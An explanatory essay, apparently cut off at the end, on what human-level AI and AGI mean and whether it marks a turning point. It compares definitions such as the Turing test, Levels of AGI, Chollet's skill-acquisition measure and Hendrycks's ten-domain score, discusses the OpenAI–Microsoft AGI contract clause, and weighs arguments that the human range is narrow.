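# Human-level artificial intelligence as a turning point: whether machines have reached it, why it is the yardstick, and what would follow

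## What is human-level AI, and why is it seen as a turning point?

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that performs about as well as people across a wide range of thinking tasks, such as writing, planning, calculating, programming and learning an unfamiliar job. Researchers have pursued it since the field began in the 1950s. Many writers also see it as a turning point, because they expect machines that match people to take over from them most of the thinking that makes machines more capable. Some describe this change as a step in evolution, in which intelligence passes from a biological species to the machines it built.

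The question is current because of claims made about GPT-6 Astra, a model that the AI company OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. At a press briefing for the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), the most common name for AI with broad human-level ability (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Within days, Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

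### Models, training, agents and benchmarks

An AI model is a mathematical function that uses a vast number of adjustable values to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most current models are neural networks, in which layers of simple units pass signals to one another through connections of varying strength. The adjustable values, called weights, are the strengths of those connections. In a model that handles images, the first layers may pick out edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped write.

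Engineers don't set a model's weights by hand. A programmer normally has to understand a solution before writing it down as rules, and nobody knows a full set of rules for answering questions in ordinary language. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed getting around this problem by building a "child machine" that could learn from a teacher's rewards and punishments. Brockman retold the proposal in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, and it fits much of what developers do now.

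Developers begin training a language model, the kind that answers in text, by having it predict each next word in an enormous quantity of writing. Whenever the prediction is off, an algorithm changes the model's weights slightly to make the right word more likely. Predicting well takes more than grammar. A model needs a fact to continue a sentence about the capital of Peru and some arithmetic to continue a worked sum. The science writer George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports a similar argument from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who thinks that mastering language opens the way to a much broader capacity.

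Reinforcement learning comes next. Developers give the model tasks they can score, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests, then adjust the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more frequent. OpenAI's announcement of its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits research on both prediction and reinforcement learning. Unlike prediction, which trains a model to match what people have written, reinforcement learning depends only on the score, so it can reward an approach that no person would have tried.

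An agent is an AI model that takes many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. For example, an agent can book a tennis court, while a chatbot can only give advice about it. OpenAI's demonstration video for Astra showed the model booking a court, and Fried describes it also formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, explains that OpenAI designed Astra to move through websites, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, so engineers don't have to build a special connection to each program.

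A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work.

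### Human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence

Whether a machine is at human level depends on how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them. Musser illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, and the first large language models, which were barely articulate but which users could ask about almost anything. Human-level AI has to do a wide range of tasks about as well as people do.

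That still leaves open which people and which tasks to use for the comparison. A system might draft a letter as well as an average adult but a contract less well than a lawyer, so whether it counts as human-level depends on the comparison chosen. This matters in practice because the abilities of current systems are very uneven, which researchers call jaggedness. They do well on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. A person who can solve graduate-level physics problems can nearly always handle an unfamiliar form or menu too, but a machine's success at one task is weaker evidence that it can do another.

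Some of the confusion about AGI comes from the term's history. A small group of researchers adopted it in the 1990s, during a slump in the field, to describe their ambition to build real thinking machines. The AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel recalls in Musser's article that "people thought you were a nutcase" for talking about it then. AI companies later took up the term, and its meaning broadened. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Agüera y Arcas holds instead that AGI arrived with the early language models, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another pioneer, argues that even today's models are not AGI, because a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet to learn.

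These people could agree on everything a given model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Brockman's and Huang's claims did not settle the matter, because neither man gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). "Human-level AI" is a plainer term because it names the yardstick, though it leaves open which humans and which tasks.

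Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all areas of thinking. This definition excludes calculators and chess programs, which excel only in narrow areas, and machines that are only slightly better than a good professional. The range between human-level AI and superintelligence is wide, and a system could stay within it for a long time. People tend to blur the distinction. Agüera y Arcas complains that many who talk about AGI now mean superintelligence, or something else, such as machine consciousness.

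### Human-level and human-like

Consciousness enters the discussion partly because people confuse two similar terms. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) distinguishes human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which means thinking the way people do, by comparable processes. A system could have either kind without the other.

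Traditional chess programs play well above the human level, but there is very little human-like in how they do it. They check millions of positions a second, following lines of play many moves deep and giving each resulting position a number. A grandmaster looks at the few moves that long experience makes stand out, and thinks about plans and threats.

A program can also be designed to work like a human mind yet have a far narrower range of abilities than an ordinary adult. Psychologists have built software models of human memory and attention, including ACT-R, one of the best known, to reproduce how people recall facts and how long they take to do it.

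Language models are harder to classify than chess programs because their output reads like something a person wrote. Yet they may be organised differently from human minds. In people, language is a distinct faculty. Musser notes that patients with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas finds no such clean separation between language and reasoning in language models. If that is right, a model could match people at both while being organised unlike any human brain.

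Subasioglu and Subasioglu think the field pays too much attention to level of performance. They complain that defining human-level AI by performance gives researchers no guidance about what to build. That may be so, but it is a point about how to run research, and a machine that matched people would do so whether or not its builders had worked from a good theory. Their more serious complaint is that a test score mixes the capacity to learn with exposure to the material. Nobody thinks a competent adult unintelligent for failing questions on a subject they have never studied, and a model's high score may likewise show only that similar questions were in its training text. Even someone who cares only about performance has to answer this objection, because it casts doubt on whether the score measures the ability at all.

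For AI to be a turning point, it has to be human-level but not necessarily human-like. If a machine can do the work of an AI researcher, it will make the next generation of machines better, however it does that work. Human-likeness matters for other questions, such as whether people can predict where a machine will fail and whether they would have any reason to regard it as an heir.

### The three claims in the idea of a turning point

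People who call human-level AI a turning point usually have three claims in mind:

1. Machines reach the human level.
2. The human level is not where they stop.
3. From then on, the growth of intelligence depends on machines more than on people.

A machine that equalled people would not necessarily surpass them, and one that surpassed them would not necessarily take over the work of making better machines.

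Machines could reach the human level and stay there. In noughts and crosses, for example, human level is the top of the scale, because a careful adult never loses, even to a perfect machine. Intelligence in general has no such obvious ceiling, but a particular way of building machines might. A model trained only to predict the next word in human writing might become about as good as the better writers and then have nothing better to imitate.

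Goertzel and the other early advocates of AGI expected machines to go beyond the human level. "The human level is an arbitrary point," he says, meaning that there is no reason to suppose humans are the pinnacle of intelligence. This is a persuasive reason to think that greater intelligence is probably possible, but it doesn't show whether any known method would achieve it or how long that would take. Reinforcement learning gives a more direct reason to doubt a ceiling at the human level, because it rewards success at a task without requiring a human example of that success. If machines do pass people, they could do so slowly or in a sudden rush, which writers call an intelligence explosion.

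Machines could also far surpass people while further growth in intelligence still depended on people. Calculators have been better than every human at arithmetic for decades, but engineers still design the next ones. The same could be true of a much more general machine if companies decided not to use it for AI research, or if it were superb at law, medicine and mathematics but poor at choosing which experiments to run.

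The claim that AI progress "depends on machines" has to be about the thinking, meaning who comes up with the ideas, designs the experiments, writes the code and judges the results. Progress has always depended on machines in another sense, since nobody could train a sizeable neural network without computers. A rough test is whether progress would slow more without the human researchers or without the AI systems that share those jobs with them.

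Put that way, the shift to machines need not wait for human-level AI. AI research is a particular set of tasks, and a jagged system might be good at many of them while still failing at things any adult can do. Fried reported that, according to OpenAI, Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. This is modest evidence, since supervision is only one part of the work and the statement leaves unclear how much of it people still did. But it suggests that AI research automation, in which AI systems design, train and test other AI systems, can grow task by task rather than all at once. If so, the words "from then on" may turn out to be the least accurate part of the third claim.

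All three claims could be true and people could still be in charge. A government or company may not be able to follow the research its machines are doing but still have the power to stop it, much as a patient can refuse an operation without understanding surgery. Whether people would keep that power is a separate question from where the growth of intelligence comes from.

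## What would count as reaching human level?

Whether machines have reached human level can depend almost entirely on how that level is defined. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested a popular argument from 2023 to 2025 that AI systems are AGI because they already outperform a well-educated adult at many thinking tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the argument could succeed only under definitions that let the person making the claim choose the tasks. It failed under definitions based on learning new skills or on the full range of human mental abilities.

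A definition of human-level AI has to specify which people the machine is compared with, which tasks count, and how much time and help each side gets. The choice of people alone can make the standard much harder or easier to meet. The comparison could be with the average adult, the expert in each task, or all people together. An average adult can't set a broken bone or draft a complicated will. A surgeon can set the bone and a lawyer can draft the will, but only people taken together can do both, along with everything else that people do.

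### Passing for a person

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer, so in 1950 he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. If interrogators can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. Turing reasoned that nobody would then have grounds for calling the person intelligent and not the machine. He also expected the game to test a broad range of abilities, because the interrogator can ask about almost anything.

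Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the Turing test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each interrogator chatted on a split screen with one person and one AI system for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. The researchers told GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to play a quiet 19-year-old who liked internet culture and used slang. Interrogators picked it as the human in 185 of its 254 games, or 73%, when guessing would have produced about 50%.

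Without the teenage character, GPT-4.5's share fell to 36%. The share for ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, was 23%, which suggests that most interrogators paid enough attention to spot a weak imitation.

Critics have long complained that the game is too easy, because people readily see a mind in simple programs. ELIZA's 23% gives this some support, although several people chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic and they expected an AI to be polite. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, concludes that the game often reveals more about how easy people are to fool than about how intelligent the machine is.

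The game can also be too hard, since the machine has to deceive while the person only has to be honest. A machine can even lose by showing too much knowledge. GPT-4.5 was instructed not to display wide knowledge, and interrogators who picked a witness as the human because of something the witness didn't know were especially likely to be right. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only about 12% of games and made small talk in 61%.

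Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the machine had to seem more human than an actual person each time. That is a fair defence of the result, but they accept that the game tests humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence. Passing it is good evidence that a machine can converse like a human for five minutes, but fairly weak evidence of human-level ability.

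The news drew little attention. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* links this to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people redefine "real" intelligence whenever a machine meets the existing definition. Vanity may play some part in that, but in this case there was also a decent reason to move on, because a machine could win without using most of the abilities that Turing expected the game to draw out.

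### Doing people's jobs

In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed testing whether machines can do people's jobs instead of whether they can imitate human conversation. His employment test, which the AGI Society includes in its list of proposed tests for AGI, measures progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. It is harder to pass than Turing's test just by sounding convincing, because an employer can check the work, such as whether a set of accounts adds up. It also allows for partial success, so nobody has to decide on which day machines reached human level.

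But the list of jobs changes over time, partly because of machines. In 1800 most people worked on farms, so a modern tractor would score well on a test based on that year's jobs. A collection of specialised machines might likewise cover a large share of today's jobs even if each could do only one.

OpenAI's charter sets a similar test, requiring "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It is stricter about quality than Nilsson's test, because the machine has to outperform the worker, not just do an acceptable job. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes it to mean that employers would prefer to hire the AI for almost any job. He judged in early 2026 that AI clearly did not meet this standard.

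A definition based on economic value can underrate or overrate a machine's abilities. Morris and colleagues point out that a machine capable of valuable work may produce no value because the law or public opinion keeps it out of use. They would count what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it. Aguilera Briones raises the opposite case, in which a firm replaces a worker with a machine that is cheaper but not as good. Some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, also have no clear price.

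The charter is unclear about whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI didn't mean to include it, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. The question matters a great deal because a system with no body can't do the central tasks of a nurse, a plumber or a cook.

Money has depended on these details. According to Scientific American, under an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft updated in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology last until OpenAI reaches AGI, and a panel of experts must verify any announcement that it has. The panel would first have to decide what "most" and "work" mean.

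Surveys of AI researchers use a still more demanding standard, "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering physical as well as cognitive tasks. The standard compares machines with all people together, so machines fall short if there is even one task that people can still do better or more cheaply.

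Even experts may not have a stable idea of what reaching human level involves. In the survey that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. It is hard to see why a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people would need another 69 years to be able to do every job. Some respondents may have been thinking about how slowly employers would adopt the machines, but the wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap.

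### Ranking machines against skilled adults

Morris and colleagues avoid a single finishing line. Their framework, Levels of AGI, rates a system separately on performance, meaning how well it does a task, and generality, meaning how many kinds of task it can do that well. The performance levels above zero are:

- **Level 1, Emerging:** equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- **Level 2, Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult.
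- **Level 3, Expert:** at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- **Level 4, Exceptional** (originally "Virtuoso"): at least as good as the 99th percentile.
- **Level 5, Superhuman:** better than every human.

"Skilled" means that the system is compared with people who have the relevant skill. A system that translates Finnish has to compete with people who know Finnish, so beating a random adult would not count. Todd defends this choice by pointing out that employers don't fill jobs with randomly selected humans.

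A system at any of these levels can be narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give the example of AlphaGo, which is Virtuoso at the board game Go but narrow. To be general, a system must reach the level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI is closest to what most people had meant by AGI. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, because these systems were Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks. The 2025 revision of their paper still listed Competent AGI as "not yet achieved".

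Separating generality from performance clarifies some old disputes. Agüera y Arcas's view that the early language models were already AGI is mainly a claim about generality, while the objection that those models were too unreliable to deserve the name is a claim about performance. Both sides could accept "Emerging AGI" as a description of the models.

However, the framework does not include a set of tests, and the word "most" is hard to apply without one. Someone who counts programming as one task will get a different result from someone who divides it into fifty. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that the framework classes systems as only narrow or general, when they vary a great deal in between. They propose five degrees of generality, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

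No human being would qualify as Competent AGI, because the standard compares a machine with skilled adults at each task. A good accountant is not also a median translator, radiologist and composer. Meeting the standard would take a group of specialists, which is closer to all people together than the phrase "median adult" suggests.

### Learning new skills

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks it is a mistake to measure intelligence by performance, because skill is only the output of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". If two people reach the same standard at chess, one after a month and the other after ten years, most of us would think the faster learner had more talent for it, but their tournament results wouldn't show the difference.

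Roughly speaking, Chollet's measure therefore gives a system a higher score the more skill it reaches and the more the new tasks differ from anything it practised on (the generalisation difficulty). The score is lower the more built-in knowledge (priors) and practice (experience) the system had. With enough built-in knowledge and practice, developers can make a system very skilled at almost anything without making it any better at coping with what they didn't foresee. Bach's complaint that today's models had to be trained on the whole internet rests on a similar idea.

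The ARC-AGI puzzles put this into practice by measuring machines against an average person on unfamiliar problems that ordinary people find easy. Machines did badly for some years, and the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private problems. GPT-6 Astra has since scored as high as 99.9% on a later version, ARC-AGI-3, though the organisers warn that a top score does not prove AGI.

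Their warning fits a criticism recorded by Aguilera Briones, that the puzzles may measure a knack for one kind of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, raises a more basic doubt about the definition. It accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether so broad a concept reduces to it.

Learning efficiency matters less for a turning point than Chollet's definition implies, since a very slow learner that became better than any person at AI research could still take over the research. But research is full of problems nobody has seen before, so a machine that was bad at solving new problems probably wouldn't get that far.

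### Ten mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it draws on the tests psychologists use on people and on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental ability into broad areas based on about a century of test results. Ten areas each count for a tenth of the total score, so a system with full marks in all of them scores 100% and counts as AGI.

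| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

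Newer models have overtaken both of these, so the scores are more useful for showing how the definition works than where AI stands now. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero in long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and retain it. In a person, that combination would indicate a neurological disorder.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers often hide gaps in a model's abilities with "capability contortions". For example, developers feed a model a long record of earlier work each time it starts, so that its working memory substitutes for long-term memory. This takes a lot of computing, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to fail on tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated detail. Someone who cares only about results might answer that a model has the ability if the workaround succeeds. The disagreement is then over which tasks the workaround can handle,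 and a memory test lasting a few minutes can't settle that.

Hendrycks and colleagues set the bar at a single well-educated adult, not the combined knowledge of all such adults. A score of 100% is still a high standard, because it requires mastery in every domain, and many graduates can't keep a beat or do calculus. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the definition also omits six physical or sensory abilities, such as touch and smell, that are part of a standard version of the underlying theory.

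Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic value as a measure of AGI. They object to a definition that OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly considered, an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, because the iPhone generated billions without being generally intelligent.

### Averages and profiles

When a test combines scores from ten domains, the choice of average can decide whether a system passes. A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth has an ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of 90%. Its geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 0% because one of the scores is zero. If the pass mark were 90%, the system would pass only under the arithmetic mean.

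The arithmetic mean lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks this is wrong for general intelligence, because abilities depend on one another and the weakest can hold back the rest. Someone who can't remember yesterday's results will have trouble running a long experiment, however good they are at mathematics. Fourati proposes calculating the score under a range of rules, from the arithmetic mean to ones that penalize weaknesses more than the geometric mean does, and averaging the results. By that method GPT-5 falls to 24% and GPT-4 to 7%.

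The harsher rules are also flawed, because scores near zero dominate them. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but only because he replaces its zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. With a true zero, the geometric mean is 0%. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage, it would have been about 39%. No one would notice so small an improvement in a model's memory, yet it would raise the overall score by about 39 points, so the geometric mean isn't a trustworthy guide to progress either.

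Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, AGI requires a score of 100%, which a system gets by either averaging rule only if it has full marks in every area. The choice of average therefore affects only how close systems that fall short appear to be, which is what most headlines about a score of 57% are about. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores.

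In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) present Google DeepMind's newest framework, which replaces the single number with a profile of ten mental faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). They propose giving the same tasks, instructions and tools to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Each system's profile would show what percentage of those adults it beats at each faculty.

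Several of those authors also worked on Levels of AGI, but the two frameworks set different standards. Levels of AGI compares a machine with people skilled at each task, while the new framework compares it with educated adults in general, who are easier to beat at any specialised skill. However, a machine can reach Competent AGI under Levels of AGI while failing a minority of tasks, whereas Burnell and colleagues treat a score below the median in even one faculty as a significant weakness. A system that scores above the median in all ten faculties matches at least half the sample. One that scores at the 99th percentile in all ten matches almost anyone in the sample, though they note that a sample of ordinary size is unlikely to include the most capable people alive.

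The profile is the more informative way to report a system with uneven abilities, but it is still largely a plan. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so models may have seen the answers in training.

### One system under eight definitions

Imagine a system without a body that programs and does mathematics as well as a leading professional. It is about as good as an average adult at other thinking tasks, except that it forgets nearly everything when a session ends.

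| Definition | Whose performance sets the bar | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | An ordinary person in conversation | Probably passes |
| Nilsson's employment test | Workers in each job | Partial score |
| OpenAI's charter | Workers, across most valuable work | Fails |
| High-level machine intelligence | All people together | Fails |
| Levels of AGI | Skilled adults at each task | Expert, but narrow; Emerging AGI overall |
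| Chollet's definition | An average person facing a new problem | Undecided |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | One well-educated adult | Below 100%, so not AGI |
| Burnell and colleagues | Adults with a secondary education | Significant weakness in memory |

The system probably passes Turing's game because five minutes is too short for its forgetfulness to show, but it might fail a game that lasted a week. Its skill at programming wouldn't help in either game, and might reveal that it is a machine.

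The system's ability to do some programming work counts toward the employment test, but it can't do the many desk jobs that require remembering what a client said last month, or the many other jobs that require manual work. Whether it meets the charter's standard would be a closer call if "work" meant only short tasks at a computer. Levels of AGI doesn't require a body, but it still places the system at Emerging because the system has an average adult's grasp of law and medicine, well below that of the median lawyer or doctor.

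Chollet's definition can't settle whether the system is intelligent, because the description covers how skilled it is but not how it acquired its skills. The system would be extremely intelligent if it became an expert programmer after reading two textbooks, but it might not be intelligent at all if it needed every program ever published.

The scoring by Hendrycks and colleagues gives little credit for the system's most impressive abilities. Programming is not one of their ten domains, and mathematics is worth at most ten points, which a well-educated adult with a good grasp of calculus could also earn. A system that could do much of the work of an AI laboratory might therefore score no better than one competent only at school subjects.

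If its developers gave the system a dependable memory, it could move above the median in all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties, and it would become employable in many more offices. It would remain at Emerging AGI until it learned those other professions, and it would still fall short of high-level machine intelligence because it couldn't do physical tasks such as changing a tyre.

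## Why compare machines with humans at all?

Nearly every definition of AGI compares machines with people, which isn't how engineers usually judge machines. They rate an aeroplane by its speed, range and load, not by how it compares with a bird. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, criticise the way most researchers compare AI with humans but still think the comparison is essential. They argue that it helps people judge which jobs AI can automate and what risks AI poses, and that it draws on everyone's sense of what humans can and can't do.

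### The only example of broad intelligence

Humans are the only known beings that do science, write symphonies and draft laws. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, looked for what makes these achievements possible and found surprisingly little that other animals lack. Chimpanzees shape tools for catching ants and termites, sometimes before they begin to forage, which suggests that they have the finished tool in mind. Besides language, Pothos and Widdows think the greatest human achievements require invention, complex inference, a body and self-awareness, and they conclude that many animals have all four. Other animals clearly lack complex language, especially written language, which lets people build on the work of millions of others they will never meet.

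For AI researchers, the human brain is proof that broad intelligence is physically possible. But with only one example, it is hard to tell which of its features matter. Someone who had only seen a sparrow fly might think that flight required feathers. Human intelligence is also partly collective. Nobody raised without books or teachers would have come up with quantum mechanics, so a machine that matched one adult could take part in science but would fall well short of what scientists achieve together.

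### Replacing a worker

The comparison with humans also matters for economic reasons. Suppose an AI system does 90% of the work on each insurance claim. The firm still needs people for the rest, and each of them can now handle about ten times as many claims, though some may lose their jobs. If the system improves enough to do the last 10%, the firm no longer needs any of them, and their wages have to compete with the cost of running the system. A small gain in ability can therefore have a very large economic effect if it lets the system do the whole job.

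Machines far short of human-level intelligence, such as combine harvesters, have replaced many workers. Agriculture's share of the US workforce fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000, according to figures that Pothos and Widdows cite. As farm jobs disappeared, people found work in factories, shops and offices, because there was still so much that machines couldn't do. A machine with broad human-level ability could do many of the new jobs as well. This seems the best reason to take the human level seriously, though it applies only to machines that are general and cheap enough to employ, and not to jobs in which customers specifically want a person.

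### A yardstick people can picture

A government minister with no training in AI knows roughly what a junior accountant can do, but probably doesn't know what a score of 81% on a benchmark means. Romero and colleagues compare the human yardstick to horsepower, the unit James Watt used to describe the power of steam engines. Watt's customers used horses to drive their mills and wanted to know how many an engine would replace. Nobody thought horses were the natural limit of power, and the unit stayed in use even though horses vary in strength, just as people vary in ability.

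Machines' abilities are uneven across tasks, so comparing them with humans can mislead, but there is some evidence that tasks harder for humans are also harder for machines. Romero and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models did worse on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams as the tasks became harder, using measures of difficulty that also fit human performance. Human comparisons are therefore more informative within one kind of task than between different kinds.

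Machines may also look uneven partly because people use themselves as the standard. Scientific American points out that human abilities are uneven too: people reason adaptably, but the skull limits how much they can store. A being with a perfect memory might find a physicist who forgets a phone number as uneven as we find a language model.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

For nearly seven years, contracts gave companies a financial reason to care whether a machine had reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause from July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars.

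In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI by profit, according to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. A profit threshold is easier to argue about in court than a phrase like "most work", but it has very little to do with intelligence.

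OpenAI (2025) announced the next attempt on October 28, 2025. An expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft both had a lot to gain or lose from the verdict, because OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

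Those terms lasted six months. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that replaced the AGI conditions with dates.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights for Microsoft | Until AGI | None; the licence is non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

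The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analysis firm that follows Microsoft, both take this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Brockman later confirmed this when reporters at the Astra briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). His claim about Astra therefore had no consequences for OpenAI under the Microsoft contract. Siegler himself thinks AGI has become a marketing term.

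A deal with Amazon may have had a similar condition. Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that the investment could depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. When the companies announced the deal in February 2026, GeekWire found that the public filings had blacked out one milestone that would oblige Amazon to pay the last $35 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company was not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached". His statement doesn't rule out a payment that starts at AGI, but the question soon lost its importance because Amazon had completed the whole investment by the end of July, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

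The contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft are better evidence that AGI is a bad trigger for contract terms than that it matters in practice, though they are often cited as proof of the latter. Both companies had good lawyers and every reason to define AGI precisely, yet they tried a profit figure and a panel before settling on fixed dates.

### The narrow human range

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, thinks the human level looks important only because people spend their lives among other people. His essay *My Childhood Role Model* contains two drawings of a scale of intelligence. The first runs from the village idiot to Einstein. The second adds a mouse and a chimpanzee, and shows the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left of a line that continues far to the right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same case in *Superintelligence* (2014), comparing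 AI progress to a train that probably won't stop, or even slow down, at the human station.

Healthy human brains have the same parts in much the same arrangement, so whatever separated Einstein from a dull neighbour was a minor variation on one design. Many other designs for a mind are possible, including ones with more memory, faster signals or a size not limited by the birth canal. An engineer improving a machine would have no particular reason to stop within the small range of designs found in human brains.

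One weakness of the drawing is that the distances along its line depend on what the line measures. Einstein and his neighbour are close together in anatomy but far apart in contributions to physics. Yudkowsky recalls that Hofstadter thought Einstein should be far to the right. Anatomy also seems a poor guide to the gap between chimpanzees and humans, since fairly modest changes to a primate brain were enough to produce a species that builds telescopes. The drawing illustrates a view about distances that nobody has measured. The time machines have taken to go from beginner to champion at particular skills is better evidence, because researchers can date it.

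The human level would matter even if Yudkowsky and Bostrom are right that human intelligence spans a narrow range. The range between the freezing and boiling points of water is tiny compared with the temperatures found in nature, such as the roughly 15 million degrees Celsius at the centre of the Sun, but it matters to anyone who depends on liquid water. Similarly, people depend for their wages, and perhaps for their safety, on being able to do things that machines can't. A narrow human range would make the comparison with humans more urgent, because there would be little time between the first machine that could do an ordinary person's job and the first that could outthink everyone.

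### Human ability is specialised too

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, objects that human intelligence is highly specialised, so there is no general intelligence for a machine to match. He asks people to imagine a device that shuffles the million or so fibres of the optic nerve, always in the same way. The brain would still receive all the information from the eye. A truly general learner would learn equally well from the fibres in any order, but LeCun expects that the brain could never learn to see properly, because it relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the scene.

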